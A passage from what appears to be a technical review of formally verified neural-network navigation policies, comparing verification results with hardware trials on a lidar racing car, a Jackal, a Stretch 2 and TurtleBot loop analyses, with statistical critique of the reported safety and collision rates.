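The racing car trials do include such a comparison. *Case Study* tested the 12 networks that use 21 lidar rays, 10 of which its set-based analysis had verified. Each network drove the car in a real corridor with the same dimensions as the modelled one, for ten seven-second runs with most reflective surfaces covered and ten more with the corridor unchanged. The table totals the 240 runs.

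| Networks | Safe runs, reflective surfaces covered | Safe runs, corridor unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| TD3, all 6 verified | 55 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| DDPG, 4 verified | 35 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| DDPG, 2 not verified | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

In the covered corridor, the verified networks drove safely in 90 of 100 runs and the unverified ones in 19 of 20. The verified networks had no advantage there, although *Case Study* concludes that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour in that setting. In the unchanged corridor, 64% of the verified networks' runs were safe, against 40% for the unverified ones. This gap comes from the training algorithm, because every TD3 network was verified. Among the DDPG networks, the verified ones did slightly worse (35% against 40%).

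The researchers attribute the 10 crashes of verified networks in the covered corridor to lidar faults that remained despite the covers. The proofs assume a lidar without faults, so these crashes don't show an error in them. The proofs also assume exact readings, but only a little over 90% of the real lidar's rays were within 5 cm of the model's prediction, even with reflected rays excluded. There was a generous margin for such errors, because the proofs were that the car stays at least 30 cm from the walls, while the trials counted any run without contact as safe.

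A reflected ray causes a much bigger error, because the wall seems to vanish in that direction. When the researchers removed five random rays near the corner in simulation, four of the networks drove safely in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of runs. On the real car in the unchanged corridor, the same four drove safely in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of ten runs. Simulating the missing rays therefore roughly predicted which networks would fail, which the proofs had not done.

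Training a network that tolerates the fault was harder. The researchers randomised the starting conditions and added noise to the readings, but none of their algorithms produced a robust network. They suggest networks with memory as one remedy, although these are harder to verify.

### More collisions, same safety rate

He and colleagues trained VIA on a simulated TurtleBot 3 and then ran the policy on the Jackal in a laboratory laid out like the simulated arena. They report 500 real trials.

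| Measure | Simulation | Jackal |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Collisions | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| Safety rate, successful runs | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Safety rate, runs with a collision | 94.4% | 91.0% |
| Overall safety rate | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Width of the speed interval | 0.019 m/s | 0.020 m/s |
| Width of the turning interval | 0.087 rad/s | 0.099 rad/s |

The increase in collisions is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The simulated collision rate is consistent with a single collision in 60 runs. If the true rate in simulation had also been 8%, the chance of seeing one collision or none in 60 runs would be about 4%.

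The number of independent hardware runs is also unclear. He and colleagues report a spread of 6.3 percentage points for the success rate and 4.0 for the collision rate. Five groups of ten runs, with 45 successes and 4 collisions in total, would give exactly these figures, but larger groups could too. If there were 40 collisions in 500 independent runs, the true rate would be between about 6% and 11%, whereas 4 in 50 would put it between about 2% and 19%.

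The safety rate, the share of recorded states that pass the one-step check described earlier, hardly reacts to collisions because it counts states and not runs. Suppose runs with and without a collision contribute equally many states. The Jackal's overall rate should then be

92% × 99.9% + 8% × 91.0% ≈ 99.2%

which matches the table. With collisions in only 1.7% of runs, the same sum gives 99.7%. Nearly five times as many collisions thus lower the overall rate by about half a percentage point, and the better result in successful runs hid even that. Within the runs that ended in a collision, the share of states that failed the check rose from 5.6% to 9.0%.

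At the states the Jackal visited, small input errors changed the commanded speed about as little as in simulation, and changed the turning rate only slightly more than in simulation. So the extra collisions are unlikely to come from the network reacting more erratically to real data.

But the rate cannot show that the robot was as safe as in simulation. He and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to sensor noise and motor delays, yet their check ignores delays and allows only a small sensor error. The check starts from the recorded state, looks up the obstacles on a map and predicts the next movement with an ideal model of a two-wheeled robot. A robot that drives at 0.5 m/s and reacts 0.2 seconds late travels 10 cm during the delay, whereas the speed interval in the table accounts for about 2 mm in a tenth of a second. The check therefore cannot establish He and colleagues' conclusion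 that the policy maintains its verified safety margins under real-world perturbations.

The trial also switched robots and moved from simulation to reality at the same time, so it doesn't show how much each change affected the results. The table for the Jackal lists no training method besides VIA. The only hardware comparison is a picture of one baseline run that came within half a metre of an obstacle, so VIA's lead over the other six methods has been shown only in simulation.

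### From 1,080 distances to 11

The FEARL trial raises the question of whether a certificate computed for the small safety module before deployment still applies on the robot. Corsi and colleagues adapted the design to work without the overhead camera view, certified 77.1% of the module's input space, and ran it on the Stretch 2 in a space of about 2.5 by 1.8 metres without retraining. A tracker on the robot and two infrared base stations supplied its position and heading.

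The module expects 11 distances between 0 and 3 metres, but the robot's lidar measures 1,080 distances around the full circle, up to 12 metres away. The team converted them as follows:

1. Pick the 11 beams closest to the angles used in simulation.
2. Replace each one with the average of the valid readings within two beams on either side.
3. Average the result over the last three to five scans, at about ten scans a second.
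4. If a direction has no valid reading, enter 3.0 metres.
5. Cut off anything above 3.0 metres.

The last step keeps every reading within the verified range. For example, it changes a reading of 7 metres to 3 metres, so the module receives inputs that the analysis covered. Without this step, a reading of 7 metres would fall outside both the certified region and the remaining region, where the shield is on. The certificate would not apply, and the rule for switching on the shield does not define what should happen there.

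Readings are easy to keep in range, but they can still be wrong. Entering 3.0 metres for a missing reading treats a direction the lidar cannot measure as free, the same error that made the racing car crash. If the lidar also returns nothing valid for objects closer than its minimum distance, an object almost touching the sensor would count as 3 metres away. Neither the certificate nor the shield can detect this, since both use the converted readings.

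Averaging over time also delays the readings. At the top speed in simulation, 0.25 m/s, the robot advances 2.5 cm between scans, so as it approaches a wall, the average of the last five scans is 5 cm longer than the true distance. The safety rules apply from a reading of 20 cm, so they take effect only when the wall is 15 cm away. Averaging neighbouring beams can cause a larger error at the edge of an object. If two of the five beams hit a post at 15 cm and the other three hit a wall at 1.5 metres, the module receives 96 cm. This is rare, because the five beams span only about 3.5 mm at the distance of the post. Using the smallest of the five readings would avoid the error.

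The trial had 18 runs with the shield and, judging by the percentages, 18 without it.

| | Reached the target | Collided | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| With shield | 11 | 0 | 7 |
| Without shield | 11 | 5 | 2 |

All five collisions happened in runs without the shield. If the shield made no difference, the chance of this would be about 2%, so it probably prevented collisions, though zero collisions in 18 runs with it is still compatible with a true rate of up to 15%. The robot did not arrive more often with the shield, and the number of runs that ended with neither a collision nor an arrival rose from two to seven, the same trade-off as in simulation.

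In one run, the tracker reported a wrong position, and the robot lost its way to the target but kept avoiding obstacles. This is expected from the design, because the safety rules use only the lidar.

Corsi and colleagues attribute the lower success rate on hardware to drift in the tracker and noise in the motors. But they compare the hardware rate of 61.1% with a simulated figure of 77.1%, which is the certified share of the input space and not a success rate, so the size of the drop is unknown. They also consider the shield's activation in 7.8% of steps consistent with the 22.9% of the input space that lacks a certificate, but almost any rate would be, since the robot does not visit all inputs equally often.

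### When a proof carries over

Engineers can check some of the conditions for reusing a proof on hardware without driving the robot. The robot must run the same weights as the verified encoding, and its software must build the inputs in the same order, units and scale. Replaying a recorded scan through both the software and the encoding and comparing the actions would reveal a mistake.

The remaining conditions concern the robot and the room. Measured distances must be accurate to within the margin in the property, and the robot must move as the property assumes. The margin in the TurtleBot queries allows for some sensor error. Suppose the lidar reads 18.6 cm for an obstacle that is really 17.1 cm away, an error within the sensor's specification. The reading is above the 18.5 cm limit, so no query forbids a forward step. After a 5 cm step, the obstacle is 12.1 cm from the lidar and 5.2 cm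 from the robot's front edge, so the robot does not hit it.

The robot then has to turn away, and its corners sweep a circle of 11.3 cm, which leaves 8 mm of clearance. If the step is 1 cm too long, a corner can touch the obstacle during the turn. An engineer can measure both errors on the robot and raise the 18.5 cm limit accordingly before running the query. A margin of this size does not help with a mirror, where the error may be several metres.

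### Loops with imperfect turns

A physical robot never repeats a loop exactly. Either the small differences accumulate until the policy outputs a forward move, or the robot stays within a range of inputs that all lead to the same turns.

The three-beam policy from the section on endless turning can keep looping even though its lidar readings differ every time. In its loop between two objects 30 cm away, each turn scored 0.1 higher than the next-best action. That margin depends on two readings, and errors of 1.5 cm in both change it by at most 0.03, so lidar noise of that size never breaks the loop.

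Turning errors can break an endless loop because they add up. Suppose the objects are posts 4 cm wide and each pair of turns shifts the heading by 1°. After four pairs, the beam misses one of the posts, the reading jumps to 1 and the robot drives forward. If the errors are random, with a typical size of 1° per turn, this takes about 14 turns. A robot that corrects its heading with a gyroscope may never drift that far and could stay trapped.

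Full cycles are more fragile. If the robot turns 29° instead of 30°, it ends each round of 12 turns 12° short of its starting heading, and soon faces directions that the query did not cover. After 360 turns it has faced every whole degree once, so it turns forever only if the policy outputs a turn at all 360 headings. This is a much stronger condition than turning at the 12 headings in the query.

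The hardware trials do not show how often physical robots get stuck in loops, or whether small sensor errors free them. Amir and colleagues report misbehaviour on the physical TurtleBot but do not say how many loops occurred or how long they lasted. The alternating loop in their figure comes from simulation, where adding an obstacle 30° to the left freed the robot. That obstacle changes one reading by a large amount, so the example is weak evidence about the effect of small errors. About 2% of runs on the Jackal, and 7 of 18 on the Stretch 2 with its shield, ended without the robot colliding or reaching its goal, but neither study describes what the robot did in those runs.

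A verifier could determine whether lidar noise can free a robot from an alternating loop that Marabou has found. An engineer would allow every reading to vary by 1.5 cm around its value and check whether any other action can then score highest. This takes four single-decision queries, one for each of the two rival actions at each of the two headings. If all four return UNSAT, noise of that size cannot free the robot. To test the turning errors, the engineer would have to build the scene and run the robot. If it is still turning after 300 turns, and each turn has the same independent chance of ending the loop, that chance is below about 1% at 95% confidence.
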